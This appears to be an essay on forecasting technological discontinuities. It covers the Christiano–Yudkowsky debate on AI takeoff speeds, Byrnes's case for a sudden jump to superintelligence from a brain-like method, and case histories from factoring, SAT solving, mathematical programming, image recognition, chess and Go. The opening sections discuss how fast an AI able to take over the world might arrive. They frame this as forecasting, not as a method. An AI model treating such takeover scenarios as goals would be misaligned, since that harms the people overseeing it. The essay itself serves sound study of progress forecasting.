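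When a capability is valuable, many people compete to build it. A slightly worse version is usually easier to build and nearly as valuable, so somebody will build and sell that first. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worth someone's while six months earlier to raise half as much, train a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and collect the profits in between.

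From this Christiano derived a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, says that output currently doubles about every 25 years. It also reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

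The earlier arithmetic helps define "slightly worse." In a field of 7% gains, the best system on the day before someone reaches a goal is within 7% of it. In a field of tenfold gains, the best system that day typically falls short by a factor of about three, and the field has probably been stuck at that level for years. A worse version comes first in both fields, but only in the field of small gains is it close enough to the goal to give a forecaster much warning.

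Christiano allows for jumps in areas where hardly anyone was competing. In an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky that September, he worked out how far AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, was ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in about five and put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After adjusting for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he settled on about 10 years, up from an estimate nearer five at the start of the conversation.

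Ten years is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Christiano's explanation is that people had invested extremely little in playing better Go, so DeepMind could make a lot of progress by trying much harder. This fits his theory, but it is easier to call a problem neglected afterwards than beforehand. Although AI research as a whole is now one of the most crowded fields, a particular approach within it can still have almost nobody working on it.

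New methods also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace. In the earlier example where method B's users started from nothing, a plot of their results would have shown a steep rise towards A's record well before B passed it. If a field is important enough for people to track its new methods, they can have some warning of even a complete change of method.

### Thresholds and the choice of measure

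Yudkowsky thinks it is invalid to infer that a slightly worse design will have a slightly smaller effect. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, whose multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations it will have about 45 with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. Raising the design's multiplication factor by 0.2% therefore multiplies the output by nearly 500 million.

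He believes AI that improves AI could have a threshold like this. Other examples don't depend on feedback. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He argued that a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations has almost no economic value.

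The reactor example is less damaging to extrapolation than it first looks. Neutron output would have been a very poor quantity to extrapolate, but the multiplication factor rose steadily as Fermi's team stacked the pile. Because they measured it and knew from theory that the threshold was 1, they could predict roughly which layer would take them past it. AI forecasters have plenty of smooth quantities but no comparable theory of which value matters.

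*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective intelligence triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from an IQ of 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Once somebody finds the right measure, the chart shows the same threefold growth in both years.

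Yudkowsky complains that people who like smooth charts as evidence can search past data for a measure that happens to be smooth. This complaint has some force in general, but it failed against the Go chart, which Christiano pointed out dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Christiano asked for examples, besides nuclear weapons, of technologies that had the sudden impact Yudkowsky expects of AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer. Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that by then aviation was becoming an ordinary industry.

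They agree about world output more than they seem to. Yudkowsky also expects it to stay on trend, because it is the sum of so many small things and because regulation and other bottlenecks limit the effect of any one invention. He just doesn't think the trend can be used to predict when a single powerful AI system will appear. He is right, for the same reason that an index of 100 tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. But his argument also means that the long, smooth history of output isn't evidence for either side, so he needs other grounds to expect a jump.

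Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements to those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies select directly for usefulness and would adopt such improvements at once. This explains humans' much greater impact without a hidden threshold, though Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a company can use an easy improvement only after someone has thought of it.

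By the end of this exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky had mostly narrowed their dispute to whether AGI will behave like an invention or like an industry. Christiano thinks inventions begin small and become industries as they grow, and he saw current AI as a typical industry already. Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from other technologies. If so, counts of past jumps can't settle the dispute, but conflicting predictions about the near future would help. The two later gave different odds for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

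### A different, brain-like method

Steven Byrnes makes the more recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he looks to the human brain for the missing method. He argues that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. He expects someone to find it, probably within 5 to 25 years, and progress to be extremely fast from then on.

He cites the cortex, the outer part of the brain, as evidence that such a method exists. It consists of some 100 million repeating units with about six layers each, which he takes to be one general learning algorithm. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, and they can take up new jobs without anyone redesigning their brains.

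Most arguments about future methods have to assume that a better one exists, but Byrnes has the advantage of a working example, the brain. It shows that matter can learn this way on modest power. It doesn't show how long people will take to find out how it works, which neuroscientists have already spent decades on, or that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes believes they can't, with any amount of extra training or software around them, but he says he won't argue for that in the essay. Models have taken on much longer tasks since he wrote it, which counts a little against him, though completing a twelve-hour task is still far from his own test of founding and running a large company unaided.

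He guesses that the new method would need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022, perhaps no more than a single gaming graphics card could provide. Once the method could do anything impressive, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this would take between zero and two calendar years. He contrasts his forecast with *AI 2027*, which puts the same progress at millions of person-years.

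This speed depends on how the method learns. In Byrnes's view, language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they become useful early and then run out of human knowledge to imitate. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did from the rules of Go. He expects it to look unimpressive until nearly all the pieces are in place. Any system that could reach human understanding would then surpass it with little extra work.

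Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in technologies with great profit potential. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also compares the search for such breakthroughs to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. A hard problem may have a short solution, so failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

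In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader, Ryan, gave a better version of Christiano's objection. He accepted that a different method might win, but argued that its first version would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times more computation than a brain. Developers would run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. The new method might bend the existing trend or continue it. He also pointed out that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. Thirty pages might be enough to explain how modern language models work, yet researchers took many years to develop them.

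The same reader questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated from its training record that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computation. An increase that large could be quick for a small system and slow for one that already used most of the available chips.

Another commenter noted that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. That suggests partial copies should be useful too. But the order matters, because an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in, even though every earlier version of the engine ran.

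Byrnes replied that he doubted grafting parts of the brain onto language models would help much, since AI researchers already know about the parts that would transfer. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the cortex is evidence that a better method exists but little evidence that partial versions of it would not be worth using. If developers find useful partial versions, they will invest in them, and the results will appear on charts of AI progress before the method is complete.

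### Predicting discoveries and predicting their rate

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can scientifically predict future discoveries, because knowing tomorrow's discovery today would mean having already made it. Since human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, he concluded that no one can predict the future course of history either.

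The middle step is convincing when applied to AI. A forecaster who could describe the successor to today's training methods in enough detail to build it would already have invented it. She can sometimes say what a new method would have to do. Szilard could do this for the nuclear chain reaction, but he still didn't know which element would work or when a chain reaction would be achieved.

However, Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries, and it does not rule out knowing roughly how often they happen. An insurer can similarly estimate how many people will die next year without knowing which people. Popper also allowed that some kinds of social prediction are possible. So someone extrapolating a whole field's results can forecast well without knowing anything about the next methods, as long as new methods keep arriving at a steady rate.

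Insurers, though, have thousands of similar deaths to count. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. It dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967, deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and chain of thought to 2024. The post uses the list to argue against the assumption that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

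Suppose such landmarks arrive at random at a constant rate. Counting from 1967, there have been four in 57 years, which gives a 30% chance of at least one more within five years. Counting from 2010, there have been three in 14 years, which gives a 66% chance. The second figure may be better, because far more people now work on AI. But it may be too high, because recent steps are easier to remember when drawing up such a list, and because starting the count at a discovery leaves out the long wait before it. The list also omits the size of each advance, so even with a correct rate, a forecaster could not predict whether the next landmark will be worth 7% or a factor of ten.

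## Case histories from computing

In some parts of computing, researchers can measure how much progress came from better methods and how much from faster hardware, because they can run an old program on a new machine or work out how many steps it would need. Three well-documented cases are factoring large numbers, solving logical formulas, and linear and integer programming.

### The 1977 estimate for RSA-129

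RSA is an encryption system named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. A user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use that number to encrypt a message. Nobody has published a faster way to break the encryption than factoring the number into its two primes.

Gardner (1977) introduced the RSA cipher to readers of *Scientific American* in *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break*. He reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125- or 126-digit product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years. The column also printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit public number, RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. They thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find a fast way to factor such numbers, though they had no proof.

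In April 1994, Atkins, Graff and colleagues recovered the message, which read "the magic words are squeamish ossifrage". *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (1994) describes how they did it and tries to reconstruct Rivest's estimate. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a third number in a billionth of a second, although Gardner had written that the estimate applied to the fastest computers of the day. Such a machine was still hard to imagine in 1994. In 40 quadrillion years it would do about 1.3 × 10³³ of these operations.

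The team suspected that Rivest was thinking of Pollard's rho method, which Wagstaff sets out in a few lines of code. To factor n, the program repeatedly squares a number, adds a constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. After about √p steps, where p is a prime factor of n, it usually finds two results whose difference is a multiple of p. Taking the greatest common divisor of that difference and n then reveals p. Finding a 63-digit prime this way needs at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications, a tenth of Rivest's number, so Rivest may have miscounted the zeros. He couldn't remember how he got the figure.

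Under the rho method, every two extra digits in the smaller prime multiply the work by ten. But rho was already a poor guide to how hard factoring was, because by 1978 RSA's inventors were using a formula for an unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel. That method needs roughly exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps. For RSA-129 that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take about 19 years at a billionth of a second per step. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, puts the 1994 computation at over 10¹⁷ elementary steps.

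The close match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out terms that nobody knew how to calculate. Still, the gap between the estimate of 40 quadrillion years and the actual result in 1994 seems to come mostly from the estimate using the wrong method for its time, and much less from unforeseeable discoveries.

### How the quadratic sieve works

The method that factored RSA-129 was the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. It builds on an old trick, writing a number as a difference of two squares. For example, 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. For most large numbers, such squares are harder to find. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik realised that u² − v² only has to be a multiple of n, the number being factored. If n divides neither u − v nor u + v, each of them shares a factor greater than 1 with n.

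Pomerance's example is n = 2041. Take values of x just above √2041, compute x² − 2041, and keep the results that break up entirely into small primes:

| x | x² − 2041 | Factors | Primes with an odd exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 3 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 2, 3, 7 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 2, 5 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 5, 7 |

None of these four numbers is a square, but each prime appears exactly twice in the last column, so every exponent in their product is even and the product is a square. Its root, v, leaves a remainder of 1416 when divided by 2041. Multiplying the four values of x gives u, which leaves a remainder of 311. The difference between the remainders is 1105, and the largest number that divides both 1105 and 2041 is 13, so 2041 = 13 × 157.

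Earlier programs spent most of their time looking for rows like these, because they tried dividing every candidate by every small prime, and almost all candidates failed. Pomerance noticed that the candidates divisible by a given prime appear at regular intervals. For example, 5 divides x² − 2041 only when x leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 on division by 5, as 46, 49 and 51 do. A program can therefore start at 46 and at 49 and mark every fifth entry from each, without testing the others. It does the same for each prime and keeps the entries with enough marks.

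Factoring RSA-129 took the same steps on a much larger scale. About 600 volunteers ran the program on more than 1,600 machines, including two fax machines. In under 220 days they collected 8.4 million usable rows built from about half a million small primes. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours finding combinations in which every exponent was even. The first three combinations gave only the trivial answer 1 × n, and the fourth gave the two prime factors.

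Pomerance had trouble getting anyone to try the quadratic sieve. Many experts were satisfied with the continued fraction method, the standard of the 1970s, and thought the new method's larger numbers were too great a handicap. In late 1982 he persuaded two researchers at Sandia Laboratories to test it on their Cray supercomputer, and it soon set records. Sandia had to scrap an encryption chip that another of its teams had built shortly before the test, because the chip relied on nobody being able to factor numbers of about 100 digits.

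### What faster hardware would have done alone

In RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes* (1995), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gives the figures needed to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better methods. He measures computing in mips-years, where one mips-year is a year's work by a machine that executes about a million instructions per second. In 1974, when people used the continued fraction method, factoring a 45-digit number took about 0.001 mips-years. RSA-129 took about 5,000 mips-years, five million times as much.

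The continued fraction method needs roughly exp(√(2 × ln n × ln ln n)) steps to factor a number n. With five million times as many steps as a 45-digit number requires, it can factor a number of about 88 digits. Faster and more numerous computers alone would therefore have raised the record by some 43 digits in twenty years, and better methods added another 41. To reach 129 digits with the old method, the volunteers would have needed about 120,000 times as much computing, or more than 70,000 years on the same machines. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a speedup of that size takes about 25 years.

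This 120,000-fold speed-up is far smaller than the one Atkins and colleagues give. They calculated that the elliptic curve method, another invention of the 1980s, would probably factor RSA-129 in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated. But Rivest's estimate assumed an outdated method and probably contained an error, whereas the figure of 120,000 is based on the method experts were actually using. Anyone quoting a speed-up from a new method should say which older method they are comparing it with.

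Hardware and method are also hard to separate. Odlyzko attributes most of the growth in computing power after 1984 to volunteers' idle workstations. The quadratic sieve made these easy to use because each machine can search its own range without waiting for the others. Some of the gain counted as hardware in the calculation would not have been available to a method that was harder to split up.

*Progress in general purpose factoring*, by AI Impacts, finds that the factoring record rose fairly steadily, by about 6 digits a year from 1988 to 2009, while the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve. The largest advance between two records equaled only about five years of earlier progress. Extrapolating the record without considering methods would therefore have worked well over those two decades, whereas Rivest's estimate, which assumed the method would not change, was far off.

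Estimates can be accurate when the method stays the same. Extrapolating from an earlier 120-digit factorization would have given an estimate of about 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, which took 4,000 to 6,000. The worst predictions failed for an identifiable reason, so the security expert Bruce Schneier (1995) went too far when he suggested in *Factoring* that if this history taught anything, it was that "making predictions is foolish".

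### Solving logical formulas

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Chip designers use it to check that two versions of a circuit behave the same way. They write a formula that is true exactly when the two versions give different outputs for the same input. If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the circuits agree.

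Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published the classic backtracking search in 1962. It guesses a value for one variable, works out any values that the guess forces, and then guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it returns to the most recent guess that still has an untried value. Suppose a formula includes these four conditions, called clauses, each of which needs at least one of its parts to be true:

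1. not a, or x, or y
2. not a, or x, or not y
3. not a, or not x, or y
4. not a, or not x, or not y

A solver guesses that a is true, then that b and c are true, although neither b nor c appears in these clauses. If it then guesses that x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 fails. If it makes x false, clause 1 forces y to be true and clause 2 fails. The mistake was setting a to true, but plain backtracking returns to c, changes it, and runs into the same two dead ends. It does this for all four combinations of b and c, reaching eight dead ends before it reconsiders a. With 30 irrelevant variables instead of two, it would reach about two billion dead ends.

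GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996, works out the cause of each dead end and records it as a new clause. The first dead end depended only on a and x, so GRASP adds "not a, or not x" and returns directly to the guess about a. The new clause forces x to be false, which leads to the second dead end. GRASP traces this one to a alone and adds the clause "not a". It reaches this clause after two dead ends, however many irrelevant variables there are.

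Paul Beame, Henry Kautz and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2004 that clause learning saves exponentially many steps on some formulas that are much less contrived than this one. Any backtracking search without learning takes exponentially long on them, even if it always guesses in the best order, while a search with learning can finish quickly. This is a proved limit on an old method, like the perceptron's, except that backtracking would eventually solve the problem.

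Matthew Moskewicz and colleagues made the approach much faster in 2001 with a solver called Chaff. They had found that solvers usually spent over 90% of their time working out forced values. Chaff tracks only two parts of each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false, because a clause with two open parts can't force anything. When guessing, it gives priority to variables that appeared in recent dead ends. On difficult problems, Chaff was 10 to 100 times faster than its rivals, including GRASP.

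According to a timeline that Chaff's developers used in talks, solvers could handle problems with about 10 variables using the 1962 search, 1,000 using GRASP and 10,000 using Chaff. Solver competitions have since included industrial problems with millions of variables. Part of this growth is due to hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

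The number of variables is a crude measure of difficulty, though. Industrial formulas have a lot of structure that learning can exploit. A person can tell by counting that 20 pigeons don't fit into 19 holes with no two sharing. The formula stating that they do fit has only 380 variables, but an ordinary clause-learning solver can't refute it in any practical amount of time. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps for such formulas.

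### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a total, such as profit, under linear limits on hours, materials and so on. An integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route.

George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region allowed by the constraints, improving the total as it goes. It can solve any linear program given enough time, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the number of corners it visits can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Later solvers added interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the region, and a version of simplex that works on a mirror image of the problem. They also made better use of the fact that most entries in a large model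 are zero.

Integer programs, whose variables must be whole numbers, show more clearly what a new method can do. The standard method, branch and bound, first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the answer contains a fraction, it splits the problem into two cases, for example one where a variable is 0 and one where it is 1, and repeats. In 1974 Robert Jeroslow published a simple problem that takes this method far too long. In one version, there are 101 variables, each of which must be 0 or 1, and twice their sum must be 101. No solution exists, because twice a whole number is even. But the method allows fractions in the variables it hasn't yet set, and these can make up the total until at least 51 variables have been set to the same value. Every branch is therefore at least 51 splits deep, and the program has to examine at least 2⁵¹ cases, which would take about 71 years at a million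 a second.

A cutting plane is an extra condition that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Dividing Jeroslow's condition by two gives a sum of 50.5, and a sum of whole numbers can't be 50.5, so the solver can stop without splitting the problem. In 1958 Ralph Gomory published a general method for producing such cuts. For decades most practitioners considered his cuts useless, because on their own they converged slowly and magnified rounding errors. In the 1990s Egon Balas and colleagues found that they worked well when combined with branch and bound.

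Because companies keep old versions of their solvers, researchers can compare several decades of software on one machine. Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX, published several of these comparisons. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022), is a more recent one.

| Comparison | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
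|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Koch and colleagues, linear | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 20-fold |
| Bixby, integer | 1991–2007 | 29,000-fold | not included |
| Koch and colleagues, integer | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 20-fold |

Martin Grötschel described a more famous case, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster computers and about 43,000 to better algorithms. This is a single model, and people probably repeat the example because the gain was so large. Bixby's average gain from better algorithms for linear programs is less than a tenth as large.

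Algorithms for linear programs doubled in speed about every 16 months in Bixby's period and about every six years in Koch's. The test problems differ, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Koch and colleagues also warn that their averages considerably understate progress, because the old software can't solve many problems that now take seconds in any reasonable time, so nobody can calculate a speedup for them. Even so, these figures suggest that new methods don't always arrive at the same rate.

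In Bixby's comparison of successive CPLEX versions, the largest single improvement for integer programs was nearly tenfold. It came in the late 1990s, when developers went through decades of published theory and put the best ideas, including Gomory's cuts, into one program. An observer in 1990 could have read about the cuts without knowing that they would matter.

### Promised methods that failed or came late

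In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machine translation might be in practical use in important fields within three to five years. Twelve years later ALPAC, a committee that advised the American government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding largely collapsed.

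The rules ran into a problem that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, pointed out in 1960. To translate "the box was in the pen", a program has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. Adding grammar rules doesn't supply that knowledge. Bar-Hillel wrote that no existing or imaginable program could work out which pen was meant. He was right about the method of his day, but current language models handle the sentence easily. Even so, better methods did not start to appear until around 1990, so a forecaster in 1954 who expected new methods to make the project work would have waited more than thirty years.

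Japan's Fifth Generation project relied on a new method from the start. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year programme, which cost about $400 million, to build highly parallel computers based on logical inference instead of arithmetic. The planners hoped these machines would understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice. By most accounts the hardware came near the lower end of its speed target, but the machines did not gain the abilities the planners had hoped for. When the programme ended in 1992, Japanese computer companies showed little interest in the results. Ordinary microprocessors had meanwhile become so fast that few customers wanted a specialized machine.

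Researchers at the University of Georgia built a computer, the Georgia Cracker, to factor numbers with the continued fraction method. It had limited success before the quadratic sieve overtook it on conventional hardware. Pomerance and two colleagues then built a computer for the quadratic sieve, named Quasimodo, but it never worked properly. Pomerance considers himself very lucky that the sieve itself was competitive, because algorithms that people invent purely on paper usually turn out too awkward to use.

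### Which cases people remember

Few people outside the field have heard of Quasimodo. This kind of selection, known as survivorship bias, can distort any collection of case histories. Suppose that only one promising method in twenty succeeds, and that people later remember 90% of the successes but 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 methods, they would remember 45 successes and about 48 failures, so a method's chance of success would look like almost 50% when it was 5%. These figures are invented because the true ones are unknown, and reading about more of the celebrated cases would not reveal them.

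Factoring, SAT and linear programming also have unusually clear measures of success. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying, and a solver either finishes or doesn't. Translation has no such test, and fields like it may progress differently. The successful cases still show that a better method alone can produce a large gain, and how. Sieving, clause learning and cutting planes all let a program skip work that the older method repeated. When a current method visibly repeats work in this way, a forecaster has some reason to suspect that a better one exists.

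Factoring also shows the risk of relying too much on past successes. In 1995 Odlyzko reviewed more than a century of estimates of the largest number people could factor, and found that all of them had been too low, mainly because of new algorithms. For example, two experts wrote in 1967 that trying to factor numbers of 25 or more digits would bring only frustration, but by 1970 one of them had helped to factor a 39-digit number. Odlyzko therefore assumed that better algorithms would keep contributing about as much as better hardware. He projected that even a small group working in secret could factor a 1,024-bit number (309 digits) in 2004 and a 1,500-bit number (about 450 digits) in 2014.

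*Integer Factoring Records*, an undated list, puts the record at 174 digits at the end of 2003, 232 digits in 2014 and 250 digits in February 2020, its latest entry. Odlyzko had stressed that his figures were possibilities, not firm forecasts, and it was sensible for someone advising on encryption to err on the high side. The records may also understate what people could have done, since nobody is known to have assembled as much computing as he imagined. But the new algorithm he allowed for never came, and the 2020 record-setters still used the number field sieve, which was already the best method when he wrote.

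## Case histories from machine learning

Unlike factoring, machine learning has had several important new methods since 2012. For a few tasks, people also recorded scores long enough to check whether a new method broke the trend and how soon others could repeat the result cheaply.

### Image recognition

From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed each year to label photographs from ImageNet, a large hand-labelled collection. Their programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each new photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

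The first two winners described each photograph using features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches. Training only taught the program to turn those features into labels. AlexNet, which won in 2012, learned its own features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes a network with eight trained layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Five of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter uses the same numbers everywhere, so a filter that can detect a vertical edge in one corner can detect one anywhere.

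Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by 1990. AlexNet combined this old idea with far more labelled photographs, cheap graphics processors and some newer training techniques. One technique passes signals through max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. A smaller test network using it reached the same training error six times faster than one using the usual smooth function. Another technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

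Five of these networks, averaged, had an error rate of 16.4%, and extra training data brought it down to 15.3%. The runner-up still used designed features and got 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump was worth three to six years of progress, depending on how one measures error:

| Measure | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Size of discontinuity |
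|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.09 | 0.45 | 4 years |
| 100 divided by error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

None of these reaches the group's ten-year threshold. But there were only two earlier contests, so the prior trend is based on a single yearly gain, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27%, AlexNet would have been about 10 years ahead of the trend on the logarithm of the error rate and 14 on the last measure. AI Impacts considers those two measures more plausible than the raw error rate, because cutting the error from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

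The years after AlexNet are more informative, because the error kept falling almost as fast. The winning error fell by 8.5% in 2011 and by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won. It then fell by an average of 33% a year to 2.25% in 2017, the last figure in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump. Someone extrapolating the 2011 rate would have predicted an error of 2.25% in about 2038, two decades too late, even though no single contest brought ten years' worth of progress at that rate.

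A forecaster who updated the trend after 2012 would have done much better. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, described a "steady reduction of error every year". AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives a 5.1% error rate for the better of two people who tried the task. The 2015 winner, ResNet, had an error rate of 3.57%.

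Repeating these results soon became easy. By early 2014 researchers at Berkeley had released Caffe, a free software library that came with a trained copy of AlexNet. In 2018 fast.ai, a small teaching and research group, nearly matched the winning result of 2014 by training a network to about 7% error in 18 minutes on $40 of rented computing.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs have improved more steadily than almost any other kind of AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates them by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines these ratings from 1984 to 2018 and reports no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump equaled about four years of progress and came in 2008, when the testers introduced faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3.

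Nearly all the programs at the top of that list worked in the same basic way. They looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions with a formula people had written and tuned, and chose the move that led to the best score against good replies. The smooth trend is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the method changes.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs using ten times as much computing were about 242 Elo points stronger. They attribute 88% of the variation in strength between 1957 and 2019 to computing power. That figure probably overstates hardware's contribution, because software improved over the same decades and a comparison based on computing alone can't separate the two. They cite a study that found a modern program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level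 on a single 1994 personal computer.

DeepMind's AlphaZero brought a very different method to chess in 2017. It learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 52 Elo points, or less than a year and a half of progress at the average rate that Thompson and colleagues measured. Strong programs draw most of their games, so Elo may understate the difference. Still, the new method barely changed the trend, because decades of work had made the old one very good.

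Go was much harder for the old method. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for who was ahead. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone avoided the need for such a formula by using Monte Carlo tree search. It judged a move by playing the game to the end many times with mostly random moves and counting how often it won. The average result is informative even though any single game is nearly worthless as a guide.

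The program also has to decide which moves deserve more trials. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, is to try the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in n trials of that move, N is the number of trials of all moves, and c sets how much the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c = 1, and move A has won 60 of 100 trials while move B has won 5 of 10. A's value is 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B's is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its value falls and the program returns to A. The program applies the same rule to the replies, so it looks furthest ahead along the most promising lines.

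It is hard to tell whether this method broke the trend in Go. Christiano estimates that programs improved by about one stone, a step in playing strength worth roughly 230 Elo points, each year from 1980 to 2015. But programs rarely played in human tournaments in the early years, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a Go programmer's warning that the early ratings are poor.

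DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network learned to predict the next move by training on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Its predictions let the search ignore most legal moves. A value network estimated who would win from any position, so the search no longer relied only on random games. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) called this estimate "a problem so hard it was believed to be impossible". In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. According to Silver (2016), people had thought this result was at least a decade away.

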